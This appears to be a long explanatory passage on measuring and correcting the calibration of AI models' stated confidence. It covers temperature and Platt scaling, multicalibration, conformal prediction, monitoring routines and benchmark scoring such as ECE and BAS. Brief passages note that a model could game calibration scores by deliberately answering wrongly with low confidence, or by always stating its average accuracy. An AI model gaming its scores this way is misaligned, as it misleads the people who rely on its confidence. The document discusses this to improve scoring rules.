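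In Guo and colleagues' tests, temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, cut the ECE of a 110-layer image classifier from 0.165 to 0.013. A more flexible correction, which mixes the scores of all 100 classes and has about 10,000 adjustable numbers, raised the uncorrected ECE to 0.255. One number was enough because the network's confidence was wrong mainly in its overall scale.

A temperature that suits one kind of question may not suit another. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tested four post-trained language models on multiple-choice questions. When they fitted the temperature on similar questions, ECE fell to between 0.02 and 0.06 for all four. When they fitted it on general question-answering data instead, ECE fell for two models and rose for the other two, including a Llama model whose ECE went from 0.178 to 0.251.

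When no marked answers are available, a post-trained model's confidence can sometimes be corrected by comparing it with its base model. Luo and colleagues chose the temperature that best matched a post-trained model to its better-calibrated base model, both in its final confidence and in how its prediction developed from layer to layer. This lowered the ECE of a Qwen model from 0.167 to 0.024, almost as low as the 0.023 they reached with marked answers. It was less successful for a Gemma model, whose ECE fell from 0.238 to 0.052. The method also requires access to the base model, which outsiders don't have for most commercial systems.

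### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

For a question with two possible outcomes, Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b:

corrected probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a·z + b))).

Here z is the model's raw score, or the log odds of its stated probability. Multiplying by a stretches or shrinks the scores, and adding b moves them all up or down. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, a forecast of 90% becomes 75%, because odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1. The base-rate correction for a new clinic is the special case where a = 1. The calibration slope that Kopanitsa tracked in hospital systems is the value of a that best fits the new outcomes.

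Isotonic regression finds the corrected values that best fit the outcomes, without assuming any particular formula. Its only condition is that a higher stated confidence never gets a lower corrected one. Suppose a model states 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on 100 answers each, and is right on 50%, 65%, 55% and 75% of them. The drop from 65% to 55% breaks the condition, so the procedure merges the two middle groups. The corrected values are 50%, 60%, 60% and 75%. Dimitriadis and colleagues used the same merging to draw their reliability diagrams.

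None of these methods can add discrimination that the confidence signal lacks, because they adjust confidence using only the model's scores. When its slope a is positive, Platt scaling keeps the answers in the same order and so leaves AUROC unchanged. Isotonic regression can create ties but never reverses the order of two answers.

Temperature scaling is a slight exception when there are more than two options, because the scores of the other options also matter. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20% to the options on one question, and 58%, 42% and 0% on another. At temperature 2, its confidence in its top answer falls to 46% on the first question and 54% on the second, which reverses their order. AUROC can therefore rise or fall slightly, but the method still uses only information already in the scores.

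### A correction that removed the harm but added little use

An experiment with SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions, shows how much this limit can matter. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, asked five language models, all since superseded, to answer each question and give their confidence. They fitted isotonic regression on 1,000 questions and tested it on 1,000 others.

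Their decision-based score, BAS, applies the grading rule of Kalai and colleagues at every confidence threshold from 0 to 1. The user accepts an answer only if the model's stated confidence c is at least the threshold. Averaged over all thresholds, a right answer earns c and a wrong one earns c + ln(1 − c), as in one of the training rewards that Tan and colleagues tested. A model that always declines scores 0.

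In the table, "constant" is roughly what each model would score if it always gave its overall accuracy as its confidence. "Perfect" is what it would score with the same answers if its confidence perfectly separated the right answers from the wrong ones. Both scores follow from the model's accuracy in the main test by Wu and colleagues.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | BAS before | BAS after | Constant | Perfect |
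|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.886 | 0.036 | −3.86 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.09 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.642 | 0.060 | −0.66 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.12 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 0.607 | 0.017 | −0.88 | 0.026 | 0.021 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.681 | 0.015 | −2.97 | 0.024 | 0.020 | 0.19 |
| Phi-4 | 0.841 | 0.018 | −3.63 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.09 |

The correction nearly eliminated the calibration error, but the decision-based score rose only to about zero. Before the correction, people who relied on the models' confidence would have done far worse than people who ignored the models; afterwards, they would have done about as well. The corrected confidence was hardly more useful than a constant, so it can't have helped much in deciding which answers to trust. Anyone who needed to be at least 50% sure would have had to reject most of the answers.

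This correction needed surprisingly little data. For GPT-oss-120B, 50 marked answers gave an ECE of 0.063, almost as good as the 0.060 from 1,000. With only 10 answers, the ECE was 0.239. With 100 it was 0.093, worse than with 50, so results from samples this small depend heavily on luck.

Changing the prompt requires no marked answers. When Wu and colleagues asked for three candidate answers with probabilities adding up to 1, the Llama model's BAS rose from −2.97 to −0.25. The change hardly affected how well confidence ranked the answers, so it too mostly corrected the scale. Presenting a model's answer to it as if it were the user's also reduces overconfidence.

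### Calibration within overlapping groups

A single correction can leave a system miscalibrated for particular groups of people or questions. *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* (2024) points out that fitting a separate correction for each group works only if the groups don't overlap. For example, a question can be both medical and in Spanish, and the corrections for those two groups may produce different confidence scores.

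Multicalibration requires a system to be approximately calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, even when the groups overlap. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced it as a standard of fairness in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. They were concerned that a lender could assign everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan, which would be calibrated for the community as a whole but would harm its creditworthy members.

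The repair works as a loop:

1. Sort the predictions into bands, such as 30% to 40%.
2. For every group and band, compare the average prediction with how often the event occurred.
3. If every gap is within the tolerance, stop.
4. Otherwise, choose a group and band with too large a gap, and move those predictions towards the observed frequency.
5. Return to step 2, because the change may have opened a gap in an overlapping group.

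Suppose a program states a 30% risk for all 400 patients in a study. The patients fall into four groups of 100, and illness strikes 50% of the older women, 30% of the older men, 30% of the younger women and 10% of the younger men. The program is calibrated overall, but 40% of the older patients fall ill and 20% of the younger ones, so the loop moves their predictions to 40% and 20%.

It then checks the women and the men. Among the women with a prediction of 40%, half fall ill, so their prediction becomes 50%. After three more corrections like this, every patient has the right predicted risk. Correcting by age alone or sex alone would have left the older women at 40%.

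The loop must end because every repair lowers the Brier score. If a group and band contain a share m of all cases and have a gap of d, closing the gap lowers the score by m·d². In the example, the first two repairs lower it by 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005 each and the other four by 0.0025 each, taking it from 0.21 to 0.19. The score can't fall below zero, so if every repair involves at least 1% of cases and a gap of at least 5 points, the loop can make at most 8,400 repairs starting from a score of 0.21. The same argument shows that multicalibration doesn't reduce accuracy as measured by squared error.

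Multicalibration can also improve discrimination, because it uses facts about each case that the original score may have ignored. In the example, it raises AUROC from 0.5 to 0.68. It can't use unrecorded differences between cases.

The main drawback is that the loop needs a lot of data. With too few cases, it will repair gaps that are due only to chance. The risk grows when the loop reuses the same data, since each repair depends on the results of earlier ones. In *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022), the loop moves predictions by only a fifth of the tolerated error at a time.

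*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that if the number of groups grows as the tolerated error ε shrinks, the number of cases needed for multicalibration grows roughly as 1/ε³. For ordinary calibration, it grows as 1/ε². Halving the tolerated error therefore takes about eight times as much data, rather than four times as much. With a fixed list of groups, the rate is 1/ε² in both cases.

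*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) shows that, for some large collections of groups, estimating a given predictor's multicalibration error can take more computation than learning a multicalibrated predictor. This problem doesn't arise with a list of twenty groups, because an auditor can check each one.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction fixes a probability in advance, such as 90%, instead of correcting one afterwards. The system then gives a range of values, or a list of possible answers, just large enough that it should contain the truth 90% of the time.

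Suppose a program forecasts tomorrow's temperature as a single number. An analyst takes 99 earlier forecasts that weren't used to train the program and sorts their errors by size. If the 90th smallest error is 4 degrees, the analyst reports each new forecast as the predicted temperature plus or minus 4 degrees.

The guarantee holds because, if the new day is like the earlier ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list. The error therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and when it is, the range contains the true value. This works however bad the program is, though a bad program will have very wide ranges.

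The argument assumes that the cases are exchangeable, which means that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. A change of season breaks this assumption. The guarantee also holds only on average across all cases. If 80% of cases are easy and 20% are hard, the ranges could contain the truth in 97.5% of the easy cases and only 60% of the hard ones, and the overall rate would still be 90%.

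Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, deal with changing conditions by adjusting the error target after each outcome. If α is the share of misses the user wants and αₜ is the target the system currently uses, the next target is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the last range missed the truth and 0 if it didn't. The step size γ is 0.005 in their experiments. With α = 0.1, a miss lowers the target from 0.1 to 0.0955, which widens the next range. A success raises it to 0.1005, which narrows the range slightly. Nine successes offset one miss, so the target settles only when about 10% of the ranges miss.

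This holds in the long run for any sequence of outcomes. If the target falls below 0, the system gives a range that includes everything, which can't miss, so the target rises again. If the target exceeds 1, the range is empty and must miss, so the target falls. The target therefore never gets far outside the interval from 0 to 1, which limits how far the share of misses can be from 10%. If the target starts at 0.1, that difference is at most 181/N after N outcomes. After 10,000 outcomes the share of misses must be within about 1.8 percentage points of 10%, but after 1,000 it could still be off by about 18 points.

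The guarantee requires no knowledge of the subject, just as the randomizing forecaster can be calibrated whatever the weather does. A program could meet the guarantee by giving an infinite range on nine days and an empty one on the tenth. Users should therefore check the width of the ranges as well as how often they contain the truth.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of how much stock prices would vary from day to day. They show results for four of the 12 stocks they examined, chosen because a fixed target clearly failed on them. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the fixed target failed during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive method, the share of successes over any two years stayed as close to 90% as it would if misses were purely random.

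A large step size makes the ranges swing between too wide and too narrow, while a small one makes them adapt slowly. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) lists several later remedies for this problem. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) notes that much of the original theory, apart from the long-run guarantee, assumes a fixed model, although updating the model is sensible when conditions change.

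### A monitoring procedure

All these corrections depend on outcomes, and a correction fitted last year may no longer fit. An organisation can find out with a fairly simple routine:

1. Record the system's confidence before anyone knows the outcome, along with the date, the version of the system, the exact prompt and the groups the case belongs to.
2. Choose a random sample of cases and find out what happened in each.
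3. Compare average confidence with the share of right answers, for each band of confidence, each important group and each period.
4. If a gap exceeds a margin set in advance, confirm it on a new sample. Then fit a new correction on some of the recent cases and test it on the rest.

The sample has to be random because the cases that people check anyway are unusual. If staff review only the answers with low confidence, they will miss confident errors. They can check doubtful answers more often if they weight the results to correct for it. If they check half of the doubtful answers and a tenth of the confident ones, each checked doubtful answer should count as 2 and each checked confident one as 10.

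The number of cases needed to estimate a rate p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, is about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d².

Estimating a rate of 90% to within 2 points requires 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0004 = 864 cases, or about 900. A margin of 5 points requires 139 cases, and a margin of 1 point requires 3,458. Rates closer to 50% require more cases, up to 2,401 for a margin of 2 points. These figures apply to each band or group separately, so 20 groups with a rate of 90% would need more than 17,000 cases for a margin of 2 points. Most organisations will have to accept wider margins for small groups.

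Testing many groups for calibration makes a false alarm more likely. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of at least one. Confirming each alarm on a new sample cuts the chance of a false alarm for any one group from 5% to 0.25%.

Late outcomes can mislead because good and bad results often arrive at different times. Suppose 90% of borrowers repay a three-year loan, and defaults occur evenly over the three years. After one year, the lender knows the final outcome of about 3% of the loans, all of them defaults. The lender should wait until every loan made in a given month has ended, or have the system separately forecast default within a year. In the meantime, it can monitor things it can measure without outcomes, such as missing inputs, which accompanied most of the loss of calibration in the hospital systems that Kopanitsa followed.

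Missing outcomes can be a bigger problem than a small sample. Suppose an organisation samples 900 answers, can't establish the truth for 100 of them, and finds that 720 of the other 800 are right. Accuracy is 90% among the answers it could check, but for the whole sample it could be anywhere from 80%, if the other 100 are all wrong, to 91%, if they are all right. Tracing those 100 cases would improve the estimate more than sampling another 900.

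For language models, someone also has to decide whether each answer is right, and a second model can do some of this work. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare short answers with reference answers, and its verdicts matched people's in all 200 cases they checked. That result is compatible with an error rate of about 1.5%, and it is little evidence of how well a model would judge long answers or questions that have no reference answer.

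## How AI systems are tested for calibration

An organisation can check its own AI system's calibration on the cases the system handles every day. Researchers who compare many systems have to give them all the same questions, and the results depend heavily on which questions they choose, how they ask for confidence and how they mark the answers.

### A test from start to finish

The tester must first choose a confidence signal. Developers of commercial models often don't give outsiders access to activations or token probabilities, so most public tests use the confidence a model states. Wu and colleagues, who proposed the decision-based score BAS in April 2026, tested twelve models this way on SimpleQA, the medical examination questions in MedQA, and the AIME mathematics problems from 2024 and 2025.

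For SimpleQA, the researchers prompted for the shortest possible answer, followed by a confidence between 0 and 1 in a fixed format. They set the temperature to 0, which makes a model choose its most probable token at every step, so chance had little effect on the answers. MedQA answers are letters and AIME answers are numbers, so both were easy to mark. On SimpleQA, a model might write "JFK" where the answer key has "John F. Kennedy", so the researchers used GPT-4o to check whether the two matched.

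The tester then has a confidence and a mark of 1 or 0 for each question, and can use them to calculate accuracy, ECE, the Brier score, AUROC and BAS.

The test changes slightly for numerical ranges and forecasts. For ranges, the tester asks for intervals that should contain the truth 90% of the time and counts how many do. For forecasts, the tester asks about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have memorised the answers, but the tester has to wait for them. In a fair comparison with human forecasters, the model and the forecasters must answer on the same date, because forecasting usually gets easier as an event approaches.

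### How the setup changes the result

Wu and colleagues used several methods to ask five models for their confidence. The table shows the BAS for each on SimpleQA, where 1 is the best possible score and a model that always declines to answer gets 0.

| Model | Answer and confidence together | Confidence in a separate step | Three candidate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −3.86 | −0.94 | −0.42 |
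| GPT-oss-120B | −0.66 | −0.61 | −0.22 |
| Grok-3-Mini | −0.86 | −0.92 | −0.50 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −2.97 | −2.05 | −0.25 |
| Phi-4 | −3.63 | −3.60 | −0.61 |

The wording of the prompt can even reverse how models rank. Llama did much worse than Grok-3-Mini when the models were asked for one answer and a confidence level, but better when they were asked for three candidate answers with probabilities adding up to 1. A test like this therefore measures the model and the prompt together.

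Testers must also decide how to score refusals. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a private set of 200 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. If a model refuses to answer, the researchers pick an option at random and record a confidence of 25%. Leaving refusals out would make models that decline the hardest questions look better than they are. But most refusals came on questions about the exact words of well-known books, and most of those refusals were over copyright, so they were little evidence of the models' confidence.

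Errors in marking usually look like overconfidence. If a model is certain and right on every question, but 10% of the reference answers are wrong, it will seem overconfident by 10 percentage points. This problem has affected Humanity's Last Exam, a prominent test of 2,500 very difficult questions from experts. According to the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the answers to the test's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. The test's creators partly replicated this finding.

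When a model marks answers, its confidence might help to identify doubtful marks. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that the verdicts of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agree better with the models' stated confidence than their predecessors' verdicts did. The newer models are therefore more consistent graders, but a verdict that agrees with a model's stated confidence can still be wrong.

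The difficulty of the questions may matter most of all. These are results for four of the models that Wu and colleagues tested, all since superseded:

| Model | MedQA: correct | ECE | AIME: correct | ECE | SimpleQA: correct | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 0.035 | 11.7% | 0.738 | 21.4% | 0.705 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.1% | 0.026 | 66.7% | 0.176 | 29.9% | 0.527 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.8% | 0.033 | 65.0% | 0.242 | 17.6% | 0.490 |
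| Grok-3 | 91.0% | 0.059 | 55.0% | 0.268 | 32.9% | 0.601 |

Someone who saw only the MedQA results would call all four models well calibrated. If GPT-4o was overconfident at every confidence level on SimpleQA and AIME, its average confidence was about 92% on SimpleQA and 86% on AIME, although its accuracy on both was 70 to 80 percentage points lower than on MedQA. A tester could therefore get almost any ECE for GPT-4o by changing the mix of easy and hard questions.

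Choosing questions because models get them wrong raises measured overconfidence more than choosing hard questions does. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page, contributors could submit a short-answer question only if several leading models had failed to answer it correctly. This favours questions on which models are confidently wrong, so models look overconfident, as almost anyone would on a quiz full of trick questions. The results are useful for comparing models, but they probably overstate how overconfident models are on the questions people usually ask.

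### The flaws of expected calibration error

ECE depends on how the tester draws the bins. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 62% confidence, of which 72 are right, and another 100 at 68%, of which 58 are right. If bins are ten points wide, all 200 answers fall into the bin from 60% to 70%. Average confidence and accuracy in that bin are both 65%, so ECE is 0. If bins are five points wide, the two groups fall into different bins, each with a gap of 10 points, and ECE is 0.10.

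ECE is also biased upward, especially on small tests. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers at 80% confidence, its accuracy on them will differ from 80% by about 3 percentage points on average. With 20 answers, the average difference is 7 points. ECE ignores the direction of these gaps, so gaps in different bins can't cancel out, and even a perfectly calibrated model usually has an ECE above zero. Using more bins increases the bias because each bin contains fewer answers. ConfidenceBench has 200 questions and ten bins, so each bin averages only 20 answers per run.

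*Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that this bias can reward dishonesty. Suppose a forecaster knows the true probabilities of 100 events, which are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. If she states these probabilities, ten events fall into each of ten bins, and chance alone gives her an ECE of about 0.10. If she instead says 50% every time, all the events fall into one bin and her ECE improves to about 0.03, even though her forecasts no longer show which events are more likely.

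Lu and colleagues fix this by squaring the total error in each bin. If sᵢ is the stated probability, qᵢ the true one and yᵢ the outcome, their score for n independent events is

(1/n²) × Σ over bins (Σ in bin (sᵢ − yᵢ))²,

and its expected value is

(1/n²) × Σ over bins (Σ in bin (sᵢ − qᵢ))² + (1/n²) × Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ).

The first part is zero if she is honest. The second part doesn't depend on what she states, so she can't lower her expected score by lying. In the example, honest forecasts and constant forecasts of 50% both have an expected score of 0.0017, because both sets are calibrated. She therefore no longer gains by hiding her knowledge, but she doesn't lose by it either.

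A model that rates its own answers could still score well by deliberately giving wrong answers with low confidence, as it could under a training reward based only on the Brier penalty. Lu and colleagues therefore add a penalty for wrong answers. This changes the expected penalty from q(1 − q) to 1 − q², where q is the probability that the answer is right, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

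The researchers compared these scores on image classifiers. The usual calibration error could make the more accurate classifiers look better or worse calibrated than the others, depending on whether the researchers used 5 bins or 2,000. The corrected scores showed the same pattern with both bin counts.

Two other replacements avoid fixed bins. Smooth ECE, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues also report, averages over nearby confidences and gives closer ones more weight, so a tiny change in confidence can't change the score abruptly. Distance from calibration is the smallest average change in the stated probabilities that would make them perfectly calibrated. In the example with 62% and 68%, changing every confidence to 65% would be enough, so the distance is at most 0.03, whatever bins a tester uses.

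### A score based on decisions

A calibration error doesn't show how much a person would gain or lose by relying on a model. BAS estimates this by applying the grading rule of Kalai and colleagues at every threshold t up to the model's stated confidence s. Averaging the rule's reward of 1 and its penalty of t/(1 − t) over thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1 gives the two formulas for BAS:

right: ∫₀ˢ 1 dt = s

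wrong: −∫₀ˢ t/(1 − t) dt = s + ln(1 − s).

If the answer has probability q of being right, the expected score is s + (1 − q) ln(1 − s). Its derivative, 1 − (1 − q)/(1 − s), is zero only when s = q, so the score is strictly proper.

Unlike the logarithmic score, BAS penalises overconfidence more than excessive caution. Suppose two models each give one right and one wrong answer. One states 99.9% confidence in both answers, and the other states 0.1% in both. They have the same logarithmic score, 3.45, and the same Brier score, 0.50. But the overconfident model has a BAS of −2.45, while the cautious one has a BAS of almost exactly 0, because nearly every user would ignore its answers.

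Testers can give more weight to high thresholds for uses such as medicine, and a model still gets its best expected score by reporting its confidence honestly. When Wu and colleagues gave high thresholds more weight, GPT-4o's score on AIME fell from −5.06 to −13.6, while DeepSeek-R1's fell only from 0.45 to 0.33.

A weakness of BAS is that a few extreme confidence values can dominate it. A wrong answer at 100% confidence would lose infinitely many points, so Wu and colleagues treat 100% as 99.99%, which makes the penalty 8.2 points. Treating it as 99% would have made the penalty 3.6. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and a medium-sized Mistral model had almost the same ECE (0.681 and 0.688), but their BAS was −2.97 and −1.26, mainly because more of Llama's wrong answers had confidence close to 100%. That difference matters to a user who would act only when a model is nearly certain, but both models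 would have misled most people.

### Recent results

ConfidenceBench, from July 2026, tested 15 models on spatial puzzles, calculations, the exact words of books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both since superseded, tied for the best Brier score among the models, at 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence.

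The researchers treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but it also rewards accuracy. Gemini got 82.7% of the answers right and the volunteer 70.5%. If each had given that percentage as their confidence on every question, their Brier scores would have been 0.143 and 0.208. By varying their confidence, the volunteer improved on this score by half and Gemini by only 28%. The volunteer's confidence was therefore more useful relative to their accuracy, but Gemini made up for this by getting more answers right. With only one volunteer and 200 questions, the comparison is weak evidence about people in general.

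The better models were underconfident on the unknowable questions. Their stated confidence was about 25%, but their guesses were right far more often than that, perhaps because some of the wrong options were easy to rule out.

Results on Humanity's Last Exam are much worse. Scale Labs asks each model for an answer and a confidence, and the model o3-mini marks the answers. The calibration error is like ECE, but with the gaps squared before averaging and the square root taken afterwards. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives the accuracy and calibration error of several models as of May 2026. The last column of the table shows roughly what each model's calibration error would be if it gave 100% confidence for every answer.

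| Model | Correct | Calibration error | If always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46% | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44% | 38 | 56 |
| Muse Spark | 41% | 50 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 47 | 64 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24% | 67 | 76 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8% | 79 | 92 |

Gemini tied for the best Brier score among the models on ConfidenceBench, but it was nearly as overconfident as a model that always claimed certainty. GPT-5.4 Pro was slightly less accurate than Gemini but much better calibrated.

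When the test first appeared, in early 2025, models typically had calibration errors above 80 and accuracy below 10%. Within months, *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported much lower errors for those two reasoning models. Errors have generally fallen since, partly because models get more answers right, which leaves less room for overconfidence. By autumn 2026, the most accurate model on Scale Labs' leaderboard got 54.8% right and had a calibration error of 39, only 6 points below the error it would have had if it had claimed certainty on every answer. The lowest error, 20, came from a less accurate model, which got 46.5% right.

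Newer models can also be very overconfident on tasks that require them to find evidence. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (September 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with an average confidence of 98.5%, and 83% were correct. In a version of the test with buried evidence, its accuracy was 79% and its average confidence was still 98%. It stated less than 90% confidence in only five of those answers, and four of the five were wrong, so its lower confidence ratings may have been informative. Claude Fable 5 used a wider range of confidence levels.

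### What developers report and what they could report

People could more easily consider calibration when choosing a model if developers published calibration results. In a 2026 review, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked for these results in the technical reports or model cards of GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. They found none, although all nine documents gave results on dozens of other tests. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 had included calibration results, but later reports did not.

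The review is presented as an illustration that may have missed isolated cases. It also doesn't cover the system cards for newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, so it can't show whether developers have changed their practice since.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose that researchers report a calibration score next to the main score on every benchmark, and that leaderboards add a column for it. They want paper reviewers to treat a missing calibration score as a flaw, like leaving out basic training settings. For questions with short answers, reporting calibration would take little extra work, because testers already mark the answers and would only need to record a confidence for each.

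A single score can mislead. Stated confidence depends on the prompt, and no standard prompt exists. Developers competing on expected calibration error (ECE) can lower it by training a model to state its average accuracy every time. Ranking models by Brier score instead would mostly reward accuracy. It would be better to publish accuracy, a calibration error and the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) together, with the exact prompt.

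Kalai and colleagues would instead change the main score so that it penalises wrong answers more than "I don't know". IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* gives an example of why this might help. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini seemed more accurate than a smaller GPT-5 model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen it. But o4-mini answered far more often and was wrong 75% of the time.

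Kate Soule, who manages the development of IBM's Granite models, warns in the same article that models could overcorrect and decline too often to be useful. The right balance depends on the penalty for a wrong answer, which is partly arbitrary. Suppose Model A answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 60 right, while Model B gets 45 right, gets 10 wrong and declines 45. If the penalty is a third of a point, A scores higher, by 46.7 to 41.7. If it is a full point, B scores higher, by 35 to 20. Testers could avoid this problem by publishing how many questions each model got right, got wrong and declined, so that users can apply their own penalties.

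RadLE 2.0, a radiology test, penalises confident errors. In July 2026, The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reported its results for 16 models on 200 cases. Participants either rated their confidence from 0 to 4 or said "I don't know", and an "I don't know" scored zero. A panel of radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, with accuracy close to that of the radiologists. According to the researchers, several models would have scored much better if they had guessed less often.

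The scoring may still encourage models to overstate their confidence. The Decoder reports that a confident wrong answer loses as many points as a confident right one gains. If gains and losses match at every confidence level, a diagnosis with a 60% chance of being right has an expected gain of 0.2 times the points at stake, so a model maximises its expected score by claiming the highest confidence. The rule would then teach models when to decline but not how to state moderate confidence, whereas a proper scoring rule would teach both.

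### Why long answers are hard to test

All these tests treat each answer as either right or wrong, but people often ask for explanations, summaries and advice. A good summary can be worded in many ways, so the probability of any one wording is almost useless as a measure of confidence. Grouping sampled answers by meaning works when each one states a single fact, but two good essays on the same subject may contain different facts without contradicting each other.

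Translation has a partial solution in programs that estimate the quality of a translation without a correct version to compare it with. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense suggest using these estimates as a confidence signal, but researchers rarely report them alongside their main results. To use the Brier score or ECE, a tester would also have to decide how good a translation must be to count as right, and scoring translations as only right or wrong discards the difference between a small slip and nonsense.

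Another approach is to divide a long answer into separate claims and compare the model's confidence in each one with whether it is true. The results depend on how testers divide the text. Suppose a model gives medical advice in ten claims and states 90% confidence in each. Nine are obvious facts and the tenth is a dangerously wrong dose. The answer looks perfectly calibrated, even though the model is as confident in the wrong dose as in the obvious facts. This method also can't detect what the answer left out.

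Claims in the same answer also tend to be wrong together. If a model confuses two people with the same name, all 20 claims in a biography it writes may be false. A tester who treats them as 20 independent results will think the evidence is much stronger than it is.

*Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) tested a claim-based method against a simple baseline that gave the model a few examples. With a small Llama model on trivia questions, the method had an ECE of 0.200, compared with 0.046 for the baseline, and both had an AUROC of about 0.54. On TruthfulQA, the method had an AUROC of 0.181, which means it usually gave more confidence to wrong answers than to right ones, while the baseline had an AUROC of 0.794. The paper lists confidence for claims that depend on one another as an open problem.
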